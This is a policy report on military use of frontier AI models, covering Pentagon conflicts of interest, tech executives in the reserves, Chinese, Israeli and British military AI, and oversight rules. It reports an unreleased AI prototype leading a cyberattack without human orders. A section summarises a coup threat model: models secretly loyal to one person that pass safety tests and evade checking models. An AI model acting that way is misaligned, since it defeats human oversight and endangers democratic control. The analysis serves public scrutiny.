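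| July 2025 | The Pentagon chooses xAI as one of four AI suppliers |
| 4 December 2025 | The Pentagon and Anthropic meet about limits on the use of Claude |
| 18 December 2025 | The government's ethics office issues a certificate for Michael to sell his stake |
| 22 December 2025 | The Pentagon announces an agreement to put Grok on GenAI.mil |
| 9 January 2026 | Michael sells the stake for $5 million to $25 million, and Hegseth orders "any lawful use" terms |
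| 2 March 2026 | Michael writes the memo that calls Anthropic a supply chain risk |

IBTimes UK puts his gain at $24 million, but the filings give only ranges, which allow for any gain between $4 million and $24.5 million. Investors' general enthusiasm for AI probably explains most of the increase, since an agreement worth at most $200 million would add little to the value of a frontier laboratory.

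The Pentagon maintains that Michael followed the rules. The filings support part of that defence, because he disclosed the stake, obtained the certificate and sold three weeks later. He sold the shares before he wrote the memo against Anthropic, so the ban could not have raised the price he got. The defence is weaker for the period before the sale, when he spent about eight months as a senior official responsible for dealings with AI companies while he owned part of one. It is not publicly known whether he took part in the decisions on xAI, or why he did not sell before the first of them. He had no known stake in xAI in September, when he told reporters that Maven's users found Grok much faster than Claude and ChatGPT, but his earlier stake makes it more important for the Pentagon to publish test results.

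Michael Obadal, the Army's under secretary, oversees its business operations and purchasing strategy. He used to be a senior director at Anduril, which sells to the Army. He has said he would give up his remaining Anduril shares and stay out of most matters affecting the company's finances. *Army leader is personally investing money in this defense contractor* (Levinthal, 2026) reports that he bought between $1,001 and $15,000 of SpaceX shares in June 2026, on the day the company went public. An Army spokesman replied that Obadal had used an ordinary online broker, as any member of the public could. The sum is small and SpaceX has no Army contracts, but the spokesman did not address whether an official in Obadal's position should own the shares.

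### Reserve officers from Silicon Valley

On 13 June 2025 the Army swore in four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. They were Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) describes them as senior advisers who would work on "targeted projects". The Pentagon announced its $200 million agreement with OpenAI the same month.

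The Army seems to have commissioned the officers before deciding what they would do. In July 2025, an Army official told Defense One (2025) that "there isn't an answer yet" about which projects they would work on. There was also little information about how they should conduct themselves.

The rules were clearer by the time three more executives joined Detachment 201 in June 2026, including Dane Knecht, the chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare. In DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026), an Army spokesman said that members must stay out of any matter that affects their own financial interests and are legally barred from choosing suppliers. They also file a confidential financial disclosure and take ethics training every year, he said, and a lawyer reviews each task. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said that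 Sankar may not work on AI programmes as a reservist but had been very helpful with managing talent.

These rules deal well with the most obvious abuse, an executive steering a contract to their own company, but less well with general advice. According to the Army, the first four officers influenced work on autonomous systems, counter-drone technology and investment in the defence industry. An officer who persuades a general that units need more autonomous systems may enlarge their employer's market without choosing a supplier. Toh and Ayoub similarly warn that the officers' advice could increase the use of their companies' technology.

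An executive who spends time with a unit can also learn what its soldiers lack, and will still know this after returning to the company. Because the disclosures are confidential and the Army has given few details of the projects, outsiders cannot check how well the recusals work. There is no public evidence that any member has broken the rules.

### Has a private figure used an unreleased model?

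No private person is known to have used an unreleased AI model for their own military or strategic purposes. Musk's power over Ukraine's operations came from satellites. The documented influence of Palantir, Anduril and their founders comes from data software, drones, investment and politics.

AI companies' own research can give them knowledge that any intelligence agency would value. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI used unreleased models to find the weaknesses in cryptography that the companies disclosed in December. The researchers promptly told the government, and no source reports that either company used the findings against anyone. An unreleased OpenAI prototype also led the July attack on Hugging Face, but no person had ordered it.

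The lack of known cases is only modest evidence that there have been none. A laboratory's leaders and staff can use a model for months before its release, and outsiders generally cannot see what they ask it. An executive who used one to prepare for a negotiation with the Pentagon, or to plan a political campaign, would probably leave no public trace.

### The argument of *AI-Enabled Coups*

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. The argument concerns future systems that outperform human experts in areas such as strategy, weapons development and hacking, so current evidence cannot confirm or refute it. Current evidence can, however, show whether the conditions the paper describes are beginning to appear.

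Their starting point is that a coup normally needs many people. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep the government running, and any of them can refuse. The argument then has three premises:

1. AI systems will be able to do the work of these soldiers and officials, so a leader will need fewer people's cooperation.
2. The systems may be loyal to one person. The loyalty could be open, if a head of state orders systems that obey only them, or secret, if someone at a laboratory trains it into a model that then passes its safety tests.
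3. A few people may have access to much stronger models than anyone else, so nobody else can match their plans or defend against them.

Each of these would make a coup easier on its own, and they also reinforce each other. For example, exclusive access to a very capable model would make it easier to hide a loyalty from weaker models that check for it.

AI reduces the need for human cooperation in some military work, but on present evidence no leader could use it to replace an army with machines. Maven reduced the staff needed for one targeting task by about 99%, but the people who could stop a coup by refusing to cooperate are mainly those with weapons. The Pentagon wants weapons that need fewer people to operate them. It requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026, and some of its projects aim to build drones that keep striking targets after they lose contact with their operators.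 However, drones still need people to maintain, arm and launch them, and some that American start-ups sent to Ukraine were unreliable, difficult to repair and easy to jam.

The Starlink case is more troubling for those relying on human refusal as a safeguard. If Reuters is right about 2022, Musk needed only one senior engineer and a few staff to cut Starlink service along part of a front line. According to one source, the engineer told colleagues, "We have to do this," and they complied. When an action requires only a handful of employees, an employer may easily get their cooperation even without AI.

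There is no public evidence of a military model with a secret loyalty to one person. Testing could easily miss such a loyalty, and cutting off the supplier's access after delivery would not remove it, because it would already be in the model's weights. Government lawyers have made a milder version of this argument, warning that Claude might arrive with restrictions that the Pentagon did not know about.

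Open loyalty is closer to current policy, but still some distance from it. The Pentagon wants models that do anything lawful and that suppliers cannot restrict. Such a model serves the institution rather than one person, and the law still limits its use. But soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders, and a model trained to refuse very little may not. The concern would be greatest if a president controlled both the models and the government lawyers who decide what is lawful, and few people could still object.

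The premise of exclusive access has the most support. A laboratory always has its models before anyone else, and the NSA had Mythos before the public did. But about 150 other organisations also had early access, and Anthropic expected comparable tools to be widely available within two years. Two companies separately found the weaknesses in cryptography, so no single laboratory had exclusive knowledge of them.

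A lead of a few months matters more when progress is faster. Suppose a laboratory is eight months ahead of its closest competitor, and the amount of useful work its AI can do doubles every four months. Its models can then do four times as much work as the competitor's. If AI begins to speed up AI research and the doubling time falls to one month, the same lead means they can do 256 times as much. These rates are invented, but they show why people who expect sudden acceleration worry much more about exclusive access than people who expect steady progress.

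### The case that the danger is overstated

Competition is the most obvious reason to doubt that one supplier could dominate. According to a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by To Vima, when the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, it could turn to other suppliers, and much of Silicon Valley accepted its terms. Davidson and colleagues recommend, among other measures, that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

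Competition protects the military only where a substitute exists. Starlink has more than 11,000 satellites. The European Union's planned alternative, IRIS², will have 348 and is due to begin launches in 2029, according to IBTimes Australia's *Musk's Starlink Admission Sparks Global Race for Independent Satellite Networks*. Maven is easier to replace than Starlink because other companies can build similar software, but switching in the middle of a war would be slow and risky. The laboratories are probably the easiest of these suppliers to replace, even though their models attract most of the public concern.

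Recruiting technical talent also benefits the public. Without people who understand the technology, the Pentagon has to rely on salespeople and is more likely to buy something that does not work. Miller credits the first Detachment 201 officers with helping the Army send software developers to operational units and find ways to make munitions faster. He argues that soldiers respond differently to someone in uniform, and notes that the officers can be deployed. This is a good argument for recruiting engineers, but a weaker one for recruiting senior executives of companies that sell to the Pentagon. An engineer who has left the industry and sold their shares could give much of the same advice without the conflict of interest.

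Governments can also ban or compel companies, and the Trump administration threatened Anthropic with both. Congress controls funding, and Himes has warned that it will withhold money for SpaceX's government systems unless he learns who ordered the Starshield cap (Cohen, Hansler and Atwood, 2026, *Trump intel chief warned no funding for Musk’s SpaceX without answers*). Withholding the money would also hurt the government, because SpaceX's services would be difficult to replace in the short term.

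These powers are good protection against a company defying the state, but not against a head of state misusing AI with a company's help, which is also part of Davidson and colleagues' argument. A president who can ban one laboratory and reward another has more control over what the remaining suppliers will refuse. Members of Congress from Silicon Valley described both dangers in a letter about Starshield published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They wrote that either a contractor had made life-and-death decisions alone or the president had ordered it to restrict an ally's military communications.

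## Do other countries do the same?

Other armed forces also use advanced language models, but most seem to get them after the public does. The clearest exception is Britain, where a government institute tested Anthropic's Mythos while the public still had no access.

| Country | Main source of models | Before or after public release? | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Published Chinese models, adapted by contractors | After; earlier access is unproven | Procurement notices |
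| Israel | Foreign cloud companies and the military's own systems | After, for GPT-4 | Press investigations, Microsoft's statements |
| France | Mistral | Unknown | Press report of a partnership |
| Ukraine | Companies that train systems on its battlefield data | Often no public version exists | Officials' statements |
| Britain | Mainly US laboratories | Before, for testing; usually after, for intelligence work | The institute's test results, an anonymous official |

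### What Chinese procurement notices show

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), publishes many of its requests to suppliers online. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of requests over six months for tools built on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory. These are a tiny share of the notices on a website that carries about 25,000 a day, but they cover much of what the Pentagon does with its own models.

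*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) describes several requests from Chinese military units for AI systems. In August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, draft documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Others wanted to use DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles, or for propaganda and "psychological attack". In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range, a network on which hackers can practise, where such models would support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

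China's military still seems to have been looking for a system like this in July 2026. A 10 July notice used the same two phrases, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), which summarises an investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives.

The PLA has also broadened its choice of models, apparently because, like the Pentagon, it does not want to depend on one laboratory. Reuters (Taipei Times, 2025) saw a dozen tenders from 2025 that involved DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. But in May 2026 a single project required models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax to run on a military network without internet access.

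Military contractors can take up a model quickly once it is public. DeepSeek published a model comparable to OpenAI's on 26 December 2024, and by the end of February 2025 military procurement records showed contractors taking it up, according to NZ Herald's *The name is Bot, James Bot*. The Pentagon took much longer to put ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, but the two periods are not comparable because GenAI.mil is a working system and the contractors were only offering to supply one.

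The main weakness of this evidence is that a procurement notice shows what a unit wants to buy, not what it received or how well it worked. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. China has also tightened control over information about military purchases, so notices for the most sensitive ones are probably missing. Patent applications are even weaker evidence. In October 2024 a Chinese weapons research academy applied to patent a way of training a military model on several kinds of intelligence, so that it could draft operational plans and help analysts study enemy forces. The application shows that the academy was interested in such a model, but not that it built one.

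Some Chinese military researchers have doubts too. Experts at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy wrote that DeepSeek's R1 model is too large for small drones. They found that the more compact V3 suited small drones better but reasoned less deeply and sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Cheung and Lau also cite evaluations in which defence institutes found uneven response times and tests too small to support firm conclusions.

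### How an army can use a model without its maker

Luong (2026) explains in *Two Loops* that most Chinese laboratories publish the weights of their models. A military contractor can download the files, carry them on a disk to an isolated network and run the model on the military's own servers. The contractor can then train the model further on military data, which can also remove many of its refusals. The model sends nothing back to the laboratory, so even if a licence forbade military use, the laboratory would have no technical way to detect a breach.

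The Pentagon needed a contract and an accredited cloud to put Claude on classified networks, so Anthropic knew it had a military customer. DeepSeek may not know which PLA units use its models. Most of the contracts for DeepSeek tools have gone to other private companies, such as 100 Trust, a hardware firm cleared for classified projects. A tender that specifies DeepSeek is therefore poor evidence that DeepSeek itself works with the military. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions.

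A laboratory that keeps its weights private can also lose some control through distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on a stronger model's answers. Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military-linked researchers use the technique widely (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Military Times, 2026). Researchers in a PLA intelligence and cyberwarfare unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise software code, then trained a Chinese model, intended to run inside military networks, on the summaries. At a university with close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to produce training data for monitoring social media, although the company does not sell access in China.

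Distillation transfers only some of a model's abilities, and both examples involved old models. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 in 2022, and the paper about the code appeared in 2025.

Running a large model also takes powerful chips, which are harder to copy than weights. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips, whose export the United States restricts, to use with DeepSeek and Qwen models. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced American hardware between 2023 and 2026, though they cannot tell how much of it the PLA obtained. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. Many of the notices require domestic technology, but others show that some units are willing to risk relying on American hardware.

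### Does the PLA get unreleased Chinese models?

No public evidence shows that China gives the PLA early access to AI models. In July 2026 Reuters, citing three anonymous sources, reported that China's commerce ministry had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's best models, including unreleased ones. The Straits Times carried the report as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*. The talks were not about early access for the PLA.

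China also had no standard procedure at the time for regulators to block a model before release or decide who could use it, according to Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026). But the government does not need a formal procedure if companies would find it unwise to refuse its requests.

The most suggestive case is the Chinese lab Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. On 14 August it announced GLM-5.3, a model so good at exploiting software flaws that the company delayed publishing the weights for two weeks. Until then, only selected security partners could use it, under controlled conditions, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used the model once the weights were public.

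The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Z.ai's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently that month. From these visits, the committees inferred with "moderate confidence" that the unit and Z.ai had a line of communication. The visitors may have wanted early access to GLM-5.3, but they could just as well have wanted help with a published model. The committees did not say what the visitors discussed. Their two Republican chairmen were arguing for tighter restrictions on Chinese AI.

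Analysts disagree about what Beijing will do when a Chinese laboratory matches Mythos. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, one contributor gave a 65% chance to a staged release in which ministries and important companies get the model first. Another thought the government would most likely keep the full model to itself. Both are forecasts about invented scenarios. A third contributor cited, as evidence for a more relaxed approach, Moonshot's release of its powerful Kimi K3 model without any obvious official scrutiny.

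### Israel and Microsoft

Israel's armed forces increased their use of GPT-4 20-fold after the Gaza war began in October 2023, according to a +972 Magazine report cited in Hindustan Times' *How spy agencies are experimenting with the newest AI models*. GPT-4 had been publicly available since that March, so Israel had no early access to it. The military also built its own ChatGPT-like tool to analyse data from its surveillance of Palestinians, according to joint investigations with the Guardian summarised in Palestine Chronicle's *Data is Power, Control* (2025).

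In August 2025 the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, collected through mass surveillance. Microsoft (2025) replied that its standard terms prohibit such use and hired a law firm to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had "ceased and disabled" some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry, including cloud storage and AI. The review was still under way but had found preliminary evidence that supported the reports. Microsoft kept providing Israel with cybersecurity services, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft disables services to Israel defence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025).

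Microsoft could do this because it ran the servers, whereas Anthropic had no way to switch off the Pentagon's copy of Claude. But Microsoft began investigating only after a newspaper published the allegations, so hosting a service doesn't ensure that a supplier notices misuse.

The cut-off may not have ended the surveillance either. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Amazon and Google had reportedly accepted "extraordinary terms" to win a contract with Israel.

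Israel is also building more of its own technology. In spring 2026 the military acknowledged for the first time that its central AI infrastructure had a role in attacks on Iran and Lebanon, as well as in defence, according to Al Jazeera's Arabic service (2026), citing the newspaper Haaretz. In November it said that AI helps it identify targets, combine intelligence about them and plan strikes faster, according to the Israeli outlet Arutz Sheva (2026). Neither report names a specific language model, and much of this work may be image recognition, as in Maven. The defence ministry has also ordered a "sovereign" AI platform from an Israeli company, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Jeen Defense wins 14.9m NIS defense AI contract*. The order is small, but a domestic supplier is less likely than Microsoft to cut the military off.

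### France, Ukraine and Britain

The French company Mistral has a partnership with AMIAD, the French military's AI agency. Its Saba model is trained on data from the Middle East and South Asia and is especially good at Arabic and some smaller regional languages, which makes it useful for intelligence work. It is not publicly known whether French forces get Mistral's models before other customers. Early access may matter less to French forces than having a supplier that the US government cannot easily control.

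In February 2025 Mistral also announced a partnership with Helsing, a German defence company, to develop vision-language-action models. These take in camera images and written instructions and produce actions, such as moving a drone. They could connect language models with drone guidance, two technologies that have mostly been separate. The announcement described what the companies planned to build, not a system soldiers were already using.

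Ukraine can offer AI companies a vast record of a modern war, which few other countries have. Reuters reported in December 2024 that a Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected two million hours of drone video since 2022. In January 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said Ukraine would let allies train their AI models on its combat data. A foreign company can use such footage to teach its software to recognise camouflaged vehicles, then test the software at the front and correct its mistakes. Ukraine gets better weapons in return, but the company can sell what it has learned to other armies. Most of this work involves image recognition and drone guidance rather than frontier language models, so there is usually no public release to compare it with.

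Britain's access to frontier models began with safety testing. The AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, got early access to Mythos and found that it succeeded at expert-level hacking tasks 73% of the time, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*. This result is not evidence that British forces have used Mythos to hack anyone.

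The separation is not complete, because GCHQ, Britain's equivalent of the NSA, reportedly got access to Mythos through the institute. What GCHQ did with it is unknown. British intelligence staff seem to get models for everyday work after the public does. An anonymous British source told The Economist, in the article Hindustan Times reprinted, that all staff have access to a language model cleared for top secret material, but described the agencies as "very, very fast followers" of the frontier.

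### Does restraint hand the advantage to a rival?

Supporters of rapid military adoption argue that a country that holds back will lose its advantage to one that doesn't. China is close enough for this to be a serious concern. *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked third on one global index in July 2026, though newer American models had pushed it down to ninth by mid-September.

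SecureWorld's *Alert* argues that restricting Mythos made little sense once anyone could download GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with similar results at finding software flaws. Z.ai reports that the later GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding known flaws but trailed both on a test of building attacks. Even if a rival catches up within months, the restriction gives defenders that time to repair their systems.

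Restricting a model's release also does not mean restraining its military use. The NSA had Mythos while the public did not, and a model that is hard to get is also hard to distil. To China, this looks more like preparation for an attack than caution. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking, but did not claim that anyone had used them against China.

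The competition argument is weak against Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance of Americans, because such surveillance would give the United States little or no advantage over the PLA. It is stronger against Anthropic's other limit, on autonomous weapons. If Chinese drones could reliably choose targets after losing contact with their operators and American ones could not, the United States might lose battles because of that limit. But the advantage depends on the systems working, and PLA researchers report overly aggressive targeting. A country may lose less by waiting for a reliable system than by sending an unreliable one into battle first.

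When a single company refuses, the business tends to go to another supplier rather than to a rival country. The Pentagon replaced Claude with other American models, and Unit 8200 reportedly turned to Amazon. These refusals caused the customers some delay and inconvenience, but there is no evidence that either gave a foreign military an advantage.

Other countries can also copy restraint. Trivium thinks Beijing saw Washington controlling access to models such as Mythos and wanted the same ability. Z.ai delayed the release of its weights even though no known rule required it to. But this restraint has a military drawback for the United States. If China stops publishing its best models, foreign hackers will find them harder to get, but the PLA could have them months before anyone outside China can study them and prepare a defence.

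## What checks exist, and what do they miss?

Most government rules on military AI address weapons, and most on frontier models address commercial products. An unreleased language model that summarises intelligence on a classified network is not obviously a weapon, and it is not an ordinary commercial product either. Some checks still apply to such a model, but most of the reporting goes to Pentagon officials or congressional committees, not to the public.

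| Check | Does it reach language models used for planning and intelligence? | Does it reach unreleased models? | Who sees the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Only as part of a weapon | Yes, on the same condition | Pentagon officials, and Congress in reports |
| Law of war | Yes, through the strike itself | Yes | Military lawyers and investigators |
| Legal review of weapons | Unclear | Unclear | Pentagon lawyers |
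| Congress's auditors and inspectors general | Yes | Possibly, usually after the fact | Congress, and partly the public |
| Model assessments under the 2026 defence law | Yes, with at least 500 users a year | Rarely | Congress, in briefings |
| Freedom-of-information law | Yes, if an agency holds a record | Yes, with redactions | Anyone |
| California's frontier AI law | Partly | Partly | State officials, and partly the public |
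| EU AI Act | Not if the use is exclusively military | Not before supply in the EU | The European Commission |

### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The Pentagon issued it in 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins and again before forces use it. The deputy defence secretary can waive these reviews for an urgent military need, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), a guide to AI rules in the annual National Defense Authorization Act.

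The directive's best-known requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service explains that a person can assess the situation and launch a weapon that then operates by itself, so a person does not have to approve each shot. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", which makes the rule sound stricter than it is.

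The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. It therefore applies to software only when that software is part of a weapon, whether or not the public can buy it. An unreleased model that guided a missile would need approval, but a model that summarises reports about possible targets for an officer probably would not.

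CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software "kill chain", which runs from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring Maven, and any language model inside it, much more clearly under the directive. It would also mean deciding which parts of a huge data system count as the weapon, and too broad a definition could require weapons approval for an ordinary map.

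In its June 2026 memorandum, NSPM-11, the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. No new version had appeared publicly by early December, so it is not known whether the Pentagon has finished the revision or what it would change. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) suggested in June that the update might relax the standard for non-lethal or lower-risk systems while keeping a person in the loop for lethal ones.

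The Pentagon can also change its rules without announcing it. In April 2026 it approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, the official procedure for deciding what to fire at. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter describes a shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of war may require "completely autonomous systems". It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

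The chapter is about the future, and the Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The doctrine is therefore better evidence of what the Pentagon wants to do than of what it does now.

NSPM-11 also ordered a classified annex by 3 September. The annex could tighten or loosen the public rules, and outsiders could not tell which. As EPIC points out, the memorandum withdrew a Biden-era policy whose published framework banned some uses of AI, identified high-impact uses that needed more scrutiny and set minimum precautions. But NSPM-11 ordered a new governance policy with reporting requirements, which could restore some of these safeguards.

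### The law of war and weapons reviews

The law of war applies to every strike, no matter what software the planners used or whether its maker has released it. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, take feasible precautions, and avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military gain. In its statement to NOTUS, the Pentagon said that responsibility lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

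This stops a commander from blaming the model, but it doesn't help an officer notice when a model's brief leaves something out. It also works mostly after the event, and only if somebody investigates. Half a year after the Pentagon opened its investigation into the Minab school strike, it still had not published the findings.

Before the Pentagon fields a weapon, its lawyers conduct a legal review to check whether forces can use it lawfully. This review suits a frontier model less well than a missile whose design stays the same for years, partly because the model may not count as a weapon and partly because its maker keeps replacing it.

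The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a Senate bill by Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would require a preliminary legal review before a covered system enters development and an updated one before fielding. But each approval would last three years and extend to any "substantially similar variant". If officials treated each new GPT model as a variant of the last, a single review could cover several generations. Jensen and colleagues' nuclear-related tests of AI models suggest that this would be a mistake, because nearly every pair of models differed significantly.

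### Testers, auditors and inspectors general

The Senate committee's bill would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons and military AI work against an enemy that adapts. But Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon had already halved the office, and that its latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The office can hardly do that job well with a third of its budget.

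NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to write standard methods for testing AI. The White House reviews the methods first, and the memorandum provides for publication only "where appropriate", so outsiders may never learn what tests a model had to pass.

Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reported on how the Pentagon builds its AI on 14 October 2026. It surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets and support tactical decisions. GAO asked how well the projects followed six principles for responsible AI that the Pentagon had issued in 2021, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Most teams had taken at least first steps towards following them. But four officials said their project's requirements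 did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use.

Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. GAO has firmer evidence of a staff shortage. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had permission to hire ten people but had filled only three posts by February, and GAO judged it unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's advice to fix the shortage but had not acted on it by 22 October. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the principles come from a memo and are not binding rules.

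Inspectors general, who investigate wrongdoing and waste within their own departments, can examine secret programmes, including any that use unreleased models. But the law lets the defence secretary stop a Pentagon inspector general's investigation on national security grounds, as long as the secretary then explains the decision to Congress. An inspector general can also choose not to investigate, as the Pentagon's reportedly did with the Starshield slowdown.

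### What Congress learns

According to Basumallik and colleagues, each of the last three annual defence laws has added a reporting duty linked to Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive. Until 2029 it must also report every year on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. When it waives a review, it must give the committees a written, unclassified explanation within 30 days.

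The public has learned much less. The Pentagon told DefenseScoop (2023) that it could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, and a year later officials were still saying little about the outcomes (DefenseScoop, 2024). The reporting duties also share the directive's main gap, because the Pentagon does not have to report a language model that helps choose targets but isn't part of a weapon.

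Another part of the 2026 law does cover such models. It requires the Pentagon to create a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028, two years after the law passed. If the military needs a new model every three months, as Judge Katsas assumed in the Anthropic case, it would go through about eight generations of models in those two years.

The law counts a system as major only if at least 500 people in the Pentagon use it in a year, and it excludes systems still in research or testing. GenAI.mil easily qualifies, but an unreleased model used by a few dozen NSA specialists would not. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users. The threshold is practical because the Pentagon could not fully assess every small experiment. A rule based on what a system can do would be harder to apply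 but would match the danger better.

Congress also ordered a committee of senior officials to prepare the Pentagon for much more advanced AI. The committee was due to be set up by 1 April 2026 and must report to Congress by 31 January 2027. By the end of June, there was no public sign that it had met. It has no staff or budget of its own, so its usefulness depends heavily on whether members of Congress keep asking about it.

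When Congress is slow, the Pentagon can sometimes go ahead without it. In September 2026 Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone programmes together. The command needs Congress's authorisation, but according to an internal memo of 30 November, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation does not arrive (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The memo concerns drones more than language models, but existing powers would probably let the Pentagon do at least as much with software, since buying a new model requires no new command.

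Oversight may increase in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has promised more public testimony and scrutiny of contracts with private companies, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

### Freedom-of-information requests

Freedom-of-information law lets anyone ask a US agency for its records on an AI model, whether the model is public, restricted or unreleased. But agencies can withhold classified information and companies' trade secrets, and those two exceptions cover most of what a reader would want to know about an unreleased model.

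The process is also slow. The public learned the terms of the July 2025 contracts 14 months after the Pentagon announced them, and only because The Intercept sued. Requests have sometimes produced earlier editions of the targeting doctrine, but NDTV reports that the only edition now available to the public dates from 2018, about four years before ChatGPT was released.

### Does delivery to a government count as a release?

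California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model. Under the act, deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, unless the third party mainly wants to evaluate it.

Giving a model to the government's testers at CAISI would therefore not count, but giving it to the NSA for real work probably would, even if the public never got access. A government variant such as Claude Gov might also count, because the act covers substantially modified versions of existing models.

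The act still reveals little about military use. Companies can redact their reports to protect national security, and the act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A laboratory that must report on a model may therefore not have to discuss what the military does with it. The act does cover models that have not been released outside the company. Large developers must send California's emergency office summaries of the risks from internal use, but the public cannot get those summaries through a records request.

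Congress may also weaken the act. Basumallik and colleagues warned in July that this year's defence bill could include another attempt to override state AI laws.

The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its rules for general-purpose models apply when a company puts a model on the European market. The Act can therefore cover commercial Gemini without covering what an army does with it. If a laboratory gives a model only to a US agency, the general-purpose rules don't apply because the model is not on the European market.

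The laboratories also review their models before release under their own policies. When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it said the models had gone through the same safety testing as its other Claude models, which suggests that it treated delivery to the government much like any other release. But Claude Gov refuses fewer requests than commercial Claude, so published results for the commercial version do not show how the government version behaves. A laboratory's risk report is even less informative about military use, because the company cannot assess how the Pentagon uses a model's answers without being able to read its prompts.

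### What Trump and Xi agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that the two countries needed "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account of the talks included the principle that AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put that agreement in a written statement after the talks.

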